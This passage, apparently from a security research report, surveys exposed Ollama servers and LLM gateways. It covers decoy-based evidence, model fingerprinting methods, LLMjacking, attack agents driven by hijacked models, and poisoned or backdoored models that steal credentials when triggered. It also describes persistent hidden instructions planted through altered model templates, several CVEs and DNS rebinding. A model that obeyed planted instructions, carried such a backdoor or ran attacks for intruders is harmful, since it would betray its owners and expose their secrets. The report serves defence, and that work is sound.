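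Decoy builders have adapted too. Elzer and colleagues gave Ollure the ability to do simple sums after seeing the early prompts. The most common test on Vectoral's decoys, a riddle whose numbers changed every time, would defeat this kind of shortcut. In one version, a farmer has 30 sheep, all but 20 run away, and the question is how many are left. A program that picks out the two numbers and subtracts gets 10, but the answer is 20.

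Speed and repetition can also reveal a decoy. A real model usually needs seconds to write, so a reply that arrives in a few milliseconds is suspicious. Ollure waits between 2.1 and 2.9 seconds to imitate a model processing a prompt. InferD has only 40 to 60 stored replies for each text generation route, so a visitor who sends more prompts than that begins to see the same content again, with small details varied.

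The same tests help when the model is real but its name may be false, either because someone used Ollama to copy it under a new name or because a gateway's owner chose the name callers see. One prompt sent to Vectoral's decoys asked for the model's exact name, then asked it to reverse the code "b4k", add 3 to the digit and capitalize the letters, which gives "K7B". Small models are more likely to get a step wrong, partly because models process text in fragments rather than single letters. A wrong answer is therefore a reason to doubt a name that suggests a large model, though a right answer doesn't confirm the name.

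These purposes are inferences from the prompts, and some of the arithmetic questions can't be tests of ability. One client asked Vectoral's decoys 6,408 times to multiply 17 by 19 and reply "ROUTER_OK 323". The prompt contains the answer, so it can only check that something at the other end follows instructions.

### Identifying a model from its answers

The obvious way to identify a model is to ask its name, but the answers are unreliable. Zenity Labs recorded 446 such requests, in more than four languages. In *LLMmap* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese found that only one of the models they tested correctly gave its exact version. Others named a different company's model, usually because their developers had trained them on that model's output. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, answered that it was GPT-3. An owner can also make a model give a false name through the system prompt, which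 contains its standing instructions.

LLMmap uses such mistakes to help identify models. It sends eight questions chosen to produce different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model under different instructions. Some ask the model about itself, and some are odd inputs, such as a sentence in several languages. Others are harmful or controversial requests, included because models word their refusals differently. A text-embedding model converts each question and answer into a list of numbers. A small neural network with about 8 million parameters then compares the eight results with patterns it learned from 42 models.

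Pasquini and colleagues trained this network on each model's answers under 75 combinations of system prompt, randomness settings and surrounding software, then tested it on combinations left out of training. It named the right model 95% of the time with eight questions and 90% with three. Its worst result, about 85%, was for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused with a retrained version of the same model.

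New models appear constantly, so it is more realistic to test LLMmap on models it wasn't trained on. A second version of the tool produces a signature for each model, and users can add signatures to a database without retraining the network. When Pasquini and colleagues left each model out of training in turn and then added only its signature, accuracy fell to 81%.

Later methods use much shorter answers. In *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), each question asks for a single word, such as a colour, a smell or a poet. Parikh built a profile for each of 94 models by counting how often it gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, the method adds up one number for every answer received and picks the model with the highest total:

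log((n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V))

Here n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer to that question in its profile, N is the number of answers to the question in the profile, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. The 0.1 prevents a single unfamiliar answer from ruling out a candidate.

Suppose the unknown model, when asked to name a smell, answers "petrichor", the scent of rain on dry ground. One candidate gave that answer five times out of eight, and another never did. Adding 0.1 to each count gives 5.1 and 0.1, and the denominator is the same for both, so this answer makes the first candidate 51 times as likely as the second. Common answers distinguish models much less.

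Parikh's method identified the exact model 54.5% of the time with ten answers and 92.5% with forty, compared with about 1% by chance. It needs more answers than LLMmap, which asks eight questions, but its panel has more than twice as many models, and a one-word answer carries less information than a paragraph. A person can also check Parikh's result by reading the answers that decided it.

Other recent methods ask for random choices, because models are predictably bad at being random. Parikh summarises three of them:

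- IRIS asks for coin tosses and digits. It reached 90% accuracy across 45 models with 16 requests.
- FLIPS asks for random sequences of two symbols. It identified 96% of 237 configurations when all of them were already known to it.
- Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses answers one token long. It is better at checking a claimed identity, with an error rate of 7.3%, than at naming an unknown model's family, which it did correctly 59.5% of the time.

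These methods are cheaper for a stranger on an open server than for an ordinary customer. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes a trade-off between accuracy and cost for customers, who pay for every question. On an exposed endpoint, the owner bears that cost.

### What a new prompt or a smaller copy changes

A different system prompt makes a model harder to identify but doesn't usually prevent identification. Parikh asked 14 models 31 questions four times each and identified all of them when they had no system prompt. The rate fell to 94% with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and to 91% with a made-up persona called Ava. With fewer questions, the persona lowered the rate by up to 16 percentage points. Some methods are more easily disrupted. In a study by Chen and colleagues that Parikh cites, one sentence about tone cut the score of a test for copied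 models from 0.978 to 0.547. LLMmap is less affected by unfamiliar instructions, probably because its training included so many.

The effect of quantization is harder to isolate. In October 2026 Parikh tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers. The providers stored their models at various levels of precision, some as low as 4 bits, and 92 of the endpoints still matched the model they advertised. A more sensitive comparison found that 18 of those 92 differed from other copies of the same model. Quantization, hidden instructions or different reasoning settings could explain the differences. FLIPS treats each quantized copy as a separate identification target. Together these results suggest that quantization leaves detectable traces but seldom makes one model look like another. None of the accuracy figures comes from exposed home servers, where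 4-bit copies and privately modified models are common.

Modified models are a particular problem for Parikh's method, which always picks the closest model it knows. It would probably identify a version retrained to stop refusing requests as the original model. LLMmap has a check for unknown models, which is right about 82% of the time.

One of the four endpoints that failed to match in Parikh's audit was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers resembled Gemma 4's. When it was asked what model it was, its responses usually identified it as Gemma 4. The token counts on its bills settled the question, because different model families divide text into tokens differently. Three test messages were billed as 20, 43 and 24 tokens, which are exactly Gemma 4's counts and higher than Maverick's. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release of Maverick, but didn't address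 the token counts.

Token counts alone are much weaker evidence. Ollama includes them in its replies, so a visitor can collect them without extra effort. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test based on them that worked perfectly on the data used to develop it. On new data, only half the cases were suitable for the test, and it recognised half of the related pairs among those. The same caution applies to other accuracy figures in this field when researchers chose their questions or thresholds using the models they report on.

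A gateway that switches between models can cause a different kind of error, because someone profiling it could combine answers from two models and correctly identify neither. *AdaptPrint* (2026), another method for identifying models, assumes that the model stays the same during a short series of questions. That assumption didn't always hold on OpenRouter, where four of ten requests for Maverick that Parikh sent without choosing a provider came back with the token counts of the endpoint serving Gemma 4.

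Owners can't easily hide a model by filtering its replies. Pasquini and colleagues tried replacing any reply that mentioned a model or company name or used typical refusal wording. LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half, but it recovered when the researchers switched to other kinds of questions. Even randomly chosen everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence, identified models well if the visitor sent enough of them. A filter that blocked those requests would also block the server's intended users.

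## What intruders do with an open endpoint

Most strangers who find an open endpoint look at the model list and leave. Those who stay can run the model for free, use it to plan attacks on other systems, change the models that other people use, or attack the machine itself. Most of the evidence again comes from decoys, which show more about what intruders want than what they achieve.

### Free computing and resale

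LLMjacking means using someone else's model or model account without permission. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term in May 2024 for the narrower crime of using stolen cloud credentials to run commercial models at the victim's expense. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, recalls that Sysdig put the worst case at $46,000 a day. That figure is an estimate of what a thief could spend on a cloud account, so it does not measure the cost to someone running Ollama on a home computer.

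By 2025, according to Clark, middlemen were selling stolen access in bulk. Pillar Security then documented a business that also used exposed endpoints, and named it Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Techzine reports that Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. In the supply chain Pillar describes, one group of machines searched for exposed AI services, and infrastructure linked to a website called silver.inc tested whether they worked. The website then used Discord and Telegram to sell access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

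The link to a shop is the most useful part of this evidence, because a decoy can't record what happens to access after someone has tested it. The 35,000 sessions are less informative because they are attempts on decoys rather than sales, and some probably had nothing to do with silver.inc. By the end of January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a search for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Pillar attributes that search to a different group.

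Ollama servers were among the targets, but access to most of them is probably hard to sell, because few people would pay for a small model they can download for free. A gateway or company chatbot with a paid account behind it is worth much more to a reseller.

When an intruder uses a purely local model, the owner pays for the electricity and gets slower replies. A home graphics card drawing 350 watts around the clock uses 8.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about $2.50 at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. A business that bought the hardware for its own staff may care more about the slower replies.

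The loss can be larger on a server that is signed in to Ollama's cloud, because strangers can use the owner's account. On a plan with a fixed monthly price, the theft costs the owner extra money if they move to a bigger plan to keep working. Intruders who use a gateway connected to an account that charges by the token can run up a bill directly, unless the owner has set a spending limit.

Cornelißen reports that Rapid7 found at least one `:cloud` entry on 79% of the open Ollama servers in its November 2026 scan. It is unknown how many of those servers were signed in, and strangers may have added some of the entries, since anyone who can reach the server can add one.

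### Planning attacks on other systems

An intruder can connect an attack program to someone else's model and let the model choose each step of the attack. The intruder pays nothing for the model, and no AI company can cut off access to it.

An attack agent runs its tools on the intruder's side, so the target's logs normally contain the address of the intruder or a proxy, not that of the model's owner. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes such an agent as running "on the hijacked infrastructure", which makes it unclear where the tools run. The hijacked server runs the model that directs the agent, and its owner loses computing time and unknowingly helps with the attack. The requests sent to the server would be excellent evidence because each one contains the agent's instructions and history, but an owner who keeps no logs can't provide them.

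Sysdig recorded one of these programs using an open Ollama server on 12 June 2026. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours. Two days later the program came back for three more sessions, totalling about six and a half hours. According to Clark, the program gave the model a series of specialist roles. In one role the model identified the target's software, in another it judged which known flaws applied, and in a third it searched captured files for passwords. In a coordinating role, it chose the next step until the program could run commands on the target. The program made well over a hundred requests for password searches, more than for any other role.

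In one version of the program, the model could only propose actions, and ordinary code checked whether they had worked, so a false report of success from the model would not count. The program also told the model to treat text from the target as data. Otherwise, a target could defend itself with prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads.

The program requested at least seven models from the server, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama can't run. Clark infers that its operator had pointed a tool built for paid services at a free server. The operator also rewrote several roles and added new ones during the first day, so the software was still being developed.

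The program attacked only private targets, which were made-up practice applications and addresses of the kind used by HackTheBox, a training service for security testers. Clark accepts that the tool might have a legitimate purpose but points out that taking the computing power is illegal either way. The case is good evidence of theft and of what the tool could be used for, but Sysdig saw no attack on an outsider.

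On 20 March 2026, someone tried to use one of Zenity Labs' decoy Ollama servers to run Strix, a well-known agent for automated security testing. They sent a 140,000-character prompt containing Strix's full instructions, under which the agent was to work for 2,000 or more steps and never ask for permission. Further messages directed it at a live French auction site. Repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was controlling the agent. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt before it made any progress.

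The demand for 2,000 steps seems to be part of Strix's standard instructions, so it is weak evidence about this user. The choice of target is more incriminating. Strix's instructions also include a claim that the agent has full authorization, but a tester hired by the auction site would have little reason to send the details through a stranger's server.

Two other visitors had connected attack tools to Zenity's decoys the day before. One gave an Ollama decoy access to 150 tools from HexStrike AI, an open-source collection for security testing, but named no target. The other connected OpenAI's coding agent Codex to a decoy gateway, which accepted a placeholder key. In the instructions, this visitor claimed legal authorization and forbade the model to give ethical warnings, but sent only greetings and test messages. The visitor's software also revealed a GitHub account and the project the visitor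 was working on.

A decoy run by Symantec, another security company, captured the most ambitious instructions. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that the instructions were to find new targets, break into web applications, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining programs, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request offered the model about 74 tools and included text meant to stop it refusing, some of which presented the theft of secrets as routine development work.

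A day later, a request from another address delivered a script for installing the Monero cryptocurrency miner XMRig, apparently on camera servers. The decoy ran neither the agent nor the script, so the 100,000 steps are only the limit set in the instructions. Nobody knows how many steps an agent of this kind has completed.

A typical exposed server might struggle with such work, because most exposed models are small and the Strix prompt is roughly 35,000 tokens long (at about four characters per token), more than many home servers can take in at once. Agents can carry out real intrusions, though. Clark mentions one from May 2026 that began with a single software flaw and reached an internal database in four steps. The agent's model ran somewhere Sysdig couldn't observe, so the case doesn't show that a hijacked local model would have been capable enough.

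Hijacked local models may also be a small part of how criminals use AI. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Cisco's Talos group of AI records that hackers had accidentally left online. These hackers mostly used closed commercial models and easily got past the safeguards, so they had one less reason to look for an unguarded model. But the records included histories from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which normally use their makers' own models, so the sample is skewed towards closed models.

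### Changing the models that other people use

An intruder who can reach Ollama's management routes can replace a model while keeping its name. The owner's programs continue to request that name and don't detect the change. The replacement might be the same model with a new system prompt, or a different model entirely. Its answers could favour a product, leave out a warning or link to a malicious site.

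The danger is greater when the model controls tools. If a developer's coding agent uses the server, an altered model can output a command that copies passwords or installs a program, and the agent may run it on the developer's machine. An intruder with access only to the server's model list can therefore reach computers that are not exposed to the internet.

Lenhard reports that visitors to Vectoral's decoys tried to replace the model being served, and calls this the most novel attack the company saw. Another campaign, partly in French, tried to save a "never refuse" persona as a new model. Of the 11,312 addresses, 342 sent requests to tamper with models or settings. The decoys had no real users, and Lenhard doesn't describe what the replacement models would have done.

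An intruder could use an open management route to deliver a poisoned model. In a demonstration that slabb describes in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the security company ProjectDiscovery retrained a model with 7 billion parameters for under $50 and connected it to a coding agent. The model behaved normally until a request contained a particular phrase, and then it stole credentials. A few test questions would not reveal such a model. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), also warns that poisoned models and training data can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code, though it focuses on models that people download themselves.

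Adding instructions to a model would take less effort than retraining it. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that a web page could have planted lasting instructions in a model that Ollama served on a Windows computer as part of NVIDIA's NemoClaw software. The page would have reached the server through the visitor's browser, so this kind of tampering doesn't always require an exposed endpoint.

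### Traces on more than half of open servers

Rapid7's scan is unusual because it covers real servers instead of decoys. On 10 November 2026, the company read the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them (54.8%). Cornelißen breaks these down by kind of trace, and the rows add up to more than 4,209 because a server can have more than one kind.

| Trace in the model list | Servers | Likely explanation |
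|---|---|---|
| Names such as `zzvitals-beacon` or `verif_sys`, some including the server's own address | 3,091 | Someone tested whether the server accepts commands |
| Models downloaded from a bare IP address | 1,817 | Someone made the server fetch a file from a machine of their choice |
| Models downloaded through free tunnels or from throwaway registries (sites that store models) | 1,721 | As above, through a temporary address |
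| `gpt-4o`, `gpt-4` or `claude-3-opus` | 1,190 | A small model under a famous name |
| Encoded paths to files on the server | 55 | Someone tried to read those files |

A marker in the list is good evidence that the server accepted a command from outside. If the list includes a model from an unfamiliar address, whoever controls that address also knows that the server can make outgoing connections. Neither entry is evidence that anyone stole files. Even on the 55 servers with file paths, Rapid7 couldn't tell whether the attempt had worked. The paths led to password files, cloud settings and, on ten servers, the private key the server uses to identify itself to Ollama. The method resembles one that worked on old versions of Ollama, but Rapid7 didn't know which versions these servers were running.

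The famous names are the weakest evidence of intrusion, since owners may have created some of these entries themselves, as Ollama's instructions suggest doing. This has little effect on the overall result, because the markers in the first row alone were on 40% of the servers, and owners would have no obvious reason to create those.

It is less clear who left the traces. GreyNoise attributed similar tests on its decoys mainly to researchers, while Zenity interprets comparable probes as preparation for an attack, partly because one came through Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Researchers also use Tor, so this is weak evidence of bad intent. Both companies were describing visits to their own decoys, and either researchers or attackers could have left the entries on Rapid7's servers. Even a researcher alters a stranger's server by adding a model to it without permission.

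The scan would also have missed intruders who deleted their entries afterwards and people who only ran the models, since ordinary prompts add nothing to the list. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the servers' owners had presumably not looked closely at their model lists for five months.

### Stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency

Thieves have more to gain from a gateway than from a plain model server, because a gateway usually stores the keys to its owner's paid accounts. The credential-stealing program that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured was made to steal such keys. It arrived in 601 requests from three addresses, sent to the part of their decoy that imitated the LiteLLM gateway.

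On a real gateway, the program would have searched the machine for passwords and keys, checking about 80 settings by name. It would then have tried to obtain the machine's identity in its owner's cloud account and use it to open the places where companies store other secrets. A single exposed gateway could therefore have cost a company much more than its AI budget. A second version that covered more cloud systems arrived three days after the first, so someone was still working on the program.

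The program was written to put whatever it found into the server's ordinary reply, so an owner who watched only for suspicious outgoing connections would not have seen the secrets leave. The capture is strong evidence of the program's purpose, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the program succeeds, because the decoy never ran it and had no real secrets. Hammouchi and Lenzini also do not settle whether one person controlled all three addresses.

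Other attackers have succeeded against real gateways. Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure* summarises Microsoft research on intruders who used flaws in LiteLLM to steal API keys and install XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner. Mining suits these machines because an intruder can profit from any computer with spare processing power, without finding a buyer for stolen data. The owner pays for the electricity and is left with a slower machine they can no longer trust.

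The largest known case is PoeLLM, malware that infected more than 3,400 servers between April and October 2026. Kapko (2026), in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*, reports the findings of Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen. PoeLLM's operator controls the botnet, a group of infected machines run by one person, through a poem on the code-sharing site GitHub. The malware picks out four words from the poem, looks up a number for each in a built-in list, and joins the numbers into the address of its control server. The operator can move the whole botnet to a new server by changing the poem. The poem contains no link or file, so a security researcher who came across it would have no reason to be suspicious.

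According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, most victims appeared to be running vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama. LiteLLM's developers had published a fix in April that probably closed the route into servers running LiteLLM. The total of more than 3,400 may include servers that weren't running models, because the botnet is also linked to Gotenberg, which converts documents, and Gitea, which stores code.

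PoeLLM is worse for server owners than the attack agents that only use the owner's model. Infected servers find and attack new victims, who then see the owner's address in their logs. Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs told Kapko that the operator had created "a private army of AI-enabled proxies". So far his group has confirmed only the scanning and the mining. The malware could also let its operator use the victims' models, but whether that had happened was still under investigation in October.

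Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, found similar malware on its model-server decoy. The program could install a miner and give an intruder lasting control. It could run any command that Ollama's user account could run, so the potential damage is greatest when the owner runs Ollama as the administrator.

In November 2026 a second family of malware began to use Ollama's download function. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), an analysis written by Anthropic's model Claude, describes this malware, which also finds its control server through a poem. Versions from mid-November onwards can offer exposed Ollama servers a fake model. When a vulnerable server downloads it, mining software is written outside the model folder. The analysis is based on the program's code, so it shows what the program can do but not how many servers it has infected. It still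 gives reason to worry about the 1,817 servers that had already downloaded something from a bare IP address, because whoever controlled those addresses had learned that the servers would do so.

### The risk of using a stranger's free endpoint

People who connect to a stranger's endpoint take a risk of their own, because whoever runs it can read what they send. On 31 August 2026 the SANS Internet Storm Center published a diary entry about a researcher's decoy endpoint. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) recounts that after scanners found the decoy, someone relabelled it with the names of popular models and listed it in directories of "free" services for developers. A real coding agent then connected to it.

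OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a summary of the diary, reports that the agent sent its conversation history, the output of its commands, the folders it was working in and a list of the tools on its user's computer. The researcher only recorded the session and triggered no tools. The agent's user may well have believed that the endpoint belonged to a legitimate service. This is one case, but it is consistent with the other evidence that resellers need working endpoints and that their customers can't easily check who owns them.

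A hostile operator could also run commands on a user's machine through an agent, because the agent runs the commands that the model's replies request. Gold (2026), in *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent*, argues that whoever supplies the model or its API can therefore run any code on that machine. The operator could target particular victims, for example by answering honestly unless a request comes from a certain country or organisation. Gold's argument applies to agents that run commands without asking. A user who approves each command or isolates the agent gives the operator much less power.

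Neither precaution protects secrets the agent has already sent, and people do misuse secrets found in prompts. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to commercial AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that this revealed a breach or misuse, and that OpenRouter disconnected three providers. Unlike those businesses, the operator of an anonymous free endpoint has no contracts or reputation to protect, so a developer who has used such an endpoint should replace every password and key the agent could have read.

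## Software flaws in model servers and gateways

Strangers who reach an open model server can run, replace or delete its models without exploiting any flaw. A flaw can let them do more, such as read the server's memory, reach other machines on the private network, or run their own programs. Some flaws also affect owners who never exposed a server, because the attack arrives through a web page or a model download.

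Researchers refer to known flaws by their CVE numbers, which identify entries in a shared public catalogue. Ollama has no login, and no update adds one. Elzer and colleagues cite a CVE number for this, CVE-2025-63389, but *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) treats the lack of a login as documented behaviour rather than a flaw.

### A model file that misstates its own size

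Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482) let strangers read parts of an Ollama server's memory. Ollama loads models from GGUF files, which begin with a list of the position and size of each tensor (a block of the model's parameters). Ollama versions before 0.17.1 used this list without checking it against the file's actual length.

An attacker could therefore upload a small file labeled as containing a large tensor and ask Ollama to quantize it. If the label gave a size of 10 megabytes but the file contained only 1, Ollama would read that megabyte and then 9 more of whatever came next in memory, and save all of it as a new model. The attacker could then tell the server to publish the model to a registry they controlled. According to *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the disclosure by Cyera, the company that found the flaw, the attack required three requests and no login.

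The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that an attacker could leak Ollama's "entire process memory". The official description, in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), is more cautious, stating that the leaked memory may include system prompts, other users' conversations, API keys and environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program). An attacker can't choose what lies next to the file in memory, but can try again.

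A leak could expose much more data when a coding agent uses the server than when the server only answers occasional questions, because the files the agent has read and the output of its commands pass through the same memory.

An attacker needs access to the API, so a server that only local programs can reach is much safer. Blocking outgoing connections to unknown registries should also prevent the attack's last step. The attack causes no crash and leaves no error in Ollama's log, so the owner of an old, exposed server can't rule out a past attack. NewMaxx recommends replacing any secret that was in such a server's environment.

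As of 10 May 2026, nobody had confirmed an attack on a real server. Elzer and colleagues' decoys later received one request that mentioned a GGUF header overflow, which is slight evidence that someone was trying to exploit flaws of this kind.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes a second, very similar memory leak in the same conversion step (CVE-2026-5757). NewMaxx could not establish whether version 0.17.1 also fixed this one.

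### The gap between the fix and the warning

Ollama released version 0.17.1 on 25 February 2026, and Cyera published its findings 69 days later, on 5 May. The original release notes did not identify the update as a security fix. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, did not respond to the request for a CVE number, and another authorised organisation, Echo, assigned one on 28 April. Security scanners generally look for known flaws by CVE number, so they had no number to match for the first two months after the release.

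There is a reasonable case for delaying publication, since the details also inform attackers. According to the timeline in *Technical Advisory* (Doussot, 2024), Ollama asked the security company NCC Group in 2024 whether it could delay publishing the details of an earlier flaw so that more users would have updated. NCC Group replied that the corrected code was already public, and published 25 days after the release.

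Delaying disclosure of a flaw protects server owners only if they update in the meantime. In 2026 they had little reason to hurry, because 0.17.1 looked like a routine release to most of them, yet anyone could study the code change for 69 days. Many would have missed the update anyway, since exposed servers often run much older versions.

CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-42248* (2026) describes two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater, in versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5. The updater did not check that an update came from Ollama, although the Mac version does check the maker's signature. It also let the update server's reply determine where the file was saved. Together, these flaws would let an attacker place a program in the Startup folder, so that Windows runs it at login.

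This attack is harder to carry out than Bleeding Llama, because the attacker first has to intercept the update connection or change a setting on the computer. NewMaxx found no published fix as of 10 May, when the current version was 0.23.2, and recommended turning off automatic downloads. Owners who did so had to install security fixes by hand.

### Names and addresses that a registry supplies

When Ollama downloads a model, the registry sends a list of the model's parts. Each part has a digest, a long code calculated from its contents, which Ollama uses to name the file. Versions before 0.1.34 did not check the digest's format, so a hostile registry could send a file path instead and make Ollama write outside its model folder. Someone who can write files anywhere on a machine can often run a program there too. In 2024, Ollama fixed the flaw, which security researchers call Probllama (CVE-2024-37032).

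Newer code contained the same kind of mistake, known as path traversal. OSV's *CVE-2026-7020* (2026) records that a separate downloader for "tensor models" also mishandled digests, and rates the flaw as low in severity and difficult to exploit. *Ollama Ollama* (Torres, 2026) lists another path traversal flaw in the download function, fixed in version 0.35.0.

A registry can also exploit the server's position on the network through server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send requests on their behalf. The server may be able to reach a private database or a router's settings page that the outsider can't. On a rented cloud machine, it can often reach a metadata service, which gives programs on that machine temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account.

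INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5530* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Ollama's download function. Ollama then added a check on redirects, which are replies that send a program to another address. But HOL's *CVE-2026-85180 lets Ollama model pulls reach internal hosts* explains that the separate downloader for tensor models did not have that check. A registry could still redirect that downloader to a private address until Ollama fixed it too, in version 0.34.2.

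| Flaw in Ollama's downloads | What Ollama failed to check | What an attacker could attempt | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-37032 (Probllama) | The form of a digest | Write files outside the model folder | Fixed in 0.1.34 |
| CVE-2026-5530 | Where a download led | Make the server contact internal addresses | Affects versions up to 0.18.1 |
| CVE-2026-7020 | A digest, in the tensor-model downloader | Reach files outside the intended folder | Affects versions up to 0.20.2 |
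| CVE-2026-85180 | A redirect, in the tensor-model downloader | Make the server contact internal addresses | Fixed in 0.34.2 |
| CVE-2026-103663 | A path in a download request | Reach files outside the intended folder | Fixed in 0.35.0 |

OSV's *CVE-2026-15685* (2026) describes another download flaw, which only let outsiders crash the server. LMDeploy, another model server, also had a request-forgery flaw in 2026 (CVE-2026-33626).

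Strangers can make an exposed Ollama server download a model from a registry they choose. If the server is closed, the owner would have to download from a hostile registry to be attacked this way, so people who use only well-known sources face much less risk.

Visitors to Elzer and colleagues' decoys tried these methods. Fifty-five download requests contained file paths, some pointing to cloud credentials or private keys, and ten contained internal addresses, including that of a cloud metadata service. An attacker who can make a vulnerable server send a request does not necessarily see the reply.

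### Attacks through the owner's browser

A web page can contain a program that runs in the visitor's browser. The browser is on the visitor's computer, so the program can try to contact a model server at 127.0.0.1 without passing through a firewall. Under the same-origin policy, browsers let a page freely read replies only from its own origin, the combination of protocol, server name and port it came from.

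Ollama also checks two request headers. One is the Origin header, in which the browser reports where the page came from. Ollama accepts an origin that is on an approved list or matches the Host header, which names the server the request is addressed to. The Host header must also contain a local name such as "localhost".

DNS rebinding gets around the browser's policy. DNS is the system that translates names into numeric addresses, and whoever owns a domain controls the answers for it. The attack has three stages:

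1. The victim opens a page on the attacker's domain, which at first leads to the attacker's server.
2. The attacker changes the domain's DNS answer to 127.0.0.1.
3. The page sends another request to the same domain. The browser sees an unchanged name and allows it, but the request now goes to the model server on the victim's own machine.

In 2024 Doussot used this method against Ollama servers that listened only on the loopback address (CVE-2024-28224). Rebinding could take as little as three seconds. A malicious page could then delete models, or read files from the computer by making Ollama package them in a model and publish it. Version 0.1.29 fixed the flaw. Ollama's check on the Host header dates from that disclosure, and it rejects these requests because the header still contains the attacker's domain after rebinding.

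However, Ollama skips the Host check whenever it listens on an address other than loopback. The Origin check doesn't help then, because both headers contain the attacker's domain and therefore match. A server that outsiders can't reach directly may still be open to a web page:

| Ollama's setup | Can a malicious web page use the API? |
|---|---|
| Loopback only, before version 0.1.29 | Yes, through DNS rebinding |
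| Loopback only, version 0.1.29 or later, default settings | No, the Host check rejects the request |
| Loopback only, but with `OLLAMA_ORIGINS` set to allow every site | Yes, even without rebinding |
| Listening on 0.0.0.0, behind a firewall that blocks incoming traffic | Yes, because the request starts inside the firewall |
| In a container that listens on 0.0.0.0, with the port published only on the host's loopback address | Probably, because Ollama sees its own listening address and skips the check |

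The last row is an inference from how the check works. It matters because an owner who publishes a container's port only on 127.0.0.1 would expect the same protection as an ordinary loopback-only server.

### Lasting instructions in a local model

NVIDIA's NemoClaw, an otherwise careful setup, switched off the Host check by starting Ollama on 0.0.0.0. It did this because it runs the AI agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can do to the computer, and the sandbox needs to reach Ollama outside it. During installation, NemoClaw displayed "Using Ollama on localhost:11434", which could lead the owner to think that only local programs had access.

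Itach and Luz (2026) showed in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* that one visit to a malicious page could alter the model used by an OpenClaw agent (CVE-2026-65105). They changed the model's template, which Ollama uses to combine all the messages in a request into a single text. The altered template added an instruction to every system message after the agent had sent it. Storing a hidden system prompt with the model did not work, because OpenClaw sends its own, which overrides the stored one. The template change persisted across conversations and affected every program that used the model.

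In the demonstration, the hidden instruction only made the agent include a marker in its reply. The result is good evidence that the change lasts, but it doesn't show how reliably a model would follow a more harmful instruction, such as inserting a weakness into code. Itach and Luz call the altered template invisible to the user, which is true in ordinary use, but an owner can find the change by reading the template through `/api/show` and comparing it with a clean copy.

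The sandbox helps protect the computer, but not the code repositories, cloud services and other accounts that the agent has permission to use.

Accounts differ on which version fixed the flaw. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed it on macOS and Linux, and that the Windows setup had only a warning. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's bulletin lists Linux versions up to 0.0.25 as affected but also names 0.0.25 as the version with the fix. On macOS and Linux, version 0.0.35 or later includes the fix by both accounts. On Windows, NVIDIA's documentation in August still described a setup that bound Ollama to 0.0.0.0 without a login.

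The official record is also easy to misread. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) mentions only information disclosure and denial of service, and NVIDIA's severity rating assumes an attacker on a neighbouring network, such as someone on the same Wi-Fi, who needs no action from the user. An administrator who relied on the record alone would not learn about the web page or the lasting change to the model.

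The Hacker News found no reports of real attacks when the research came out on 25 August. Less than four weeks later, a visitor to Elzer and colleagues' decoys tried to create a model with an altered template and included this flaw's CVE number in the model's name. The visitor used the open API, so this was not a browser attack. Some of the visitor's other requests cited CVE numbers that were unrelated or did not exist, which suggests a careless automated test rather than a skilled attacker.

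An attacker can also use DNS rebinding to bypass a server's address checks. The attacker's domain name resolves to a permitted address when the server checks it and to a private one when the server fetches the file. NVIDIA Dynamo, which runs models across many machines, can fetch images and other media for a model. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47617* (2026) describes how an attacker could use rebinding to make Dynamo send requests to internal addresses.

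### Data that model servers accept from each other

Some models are too large for one machine, so a model server may divide the work among several. These machines exchange data over separate connections, which often require no login because the developers assumed that only the owner's machines could reach them.

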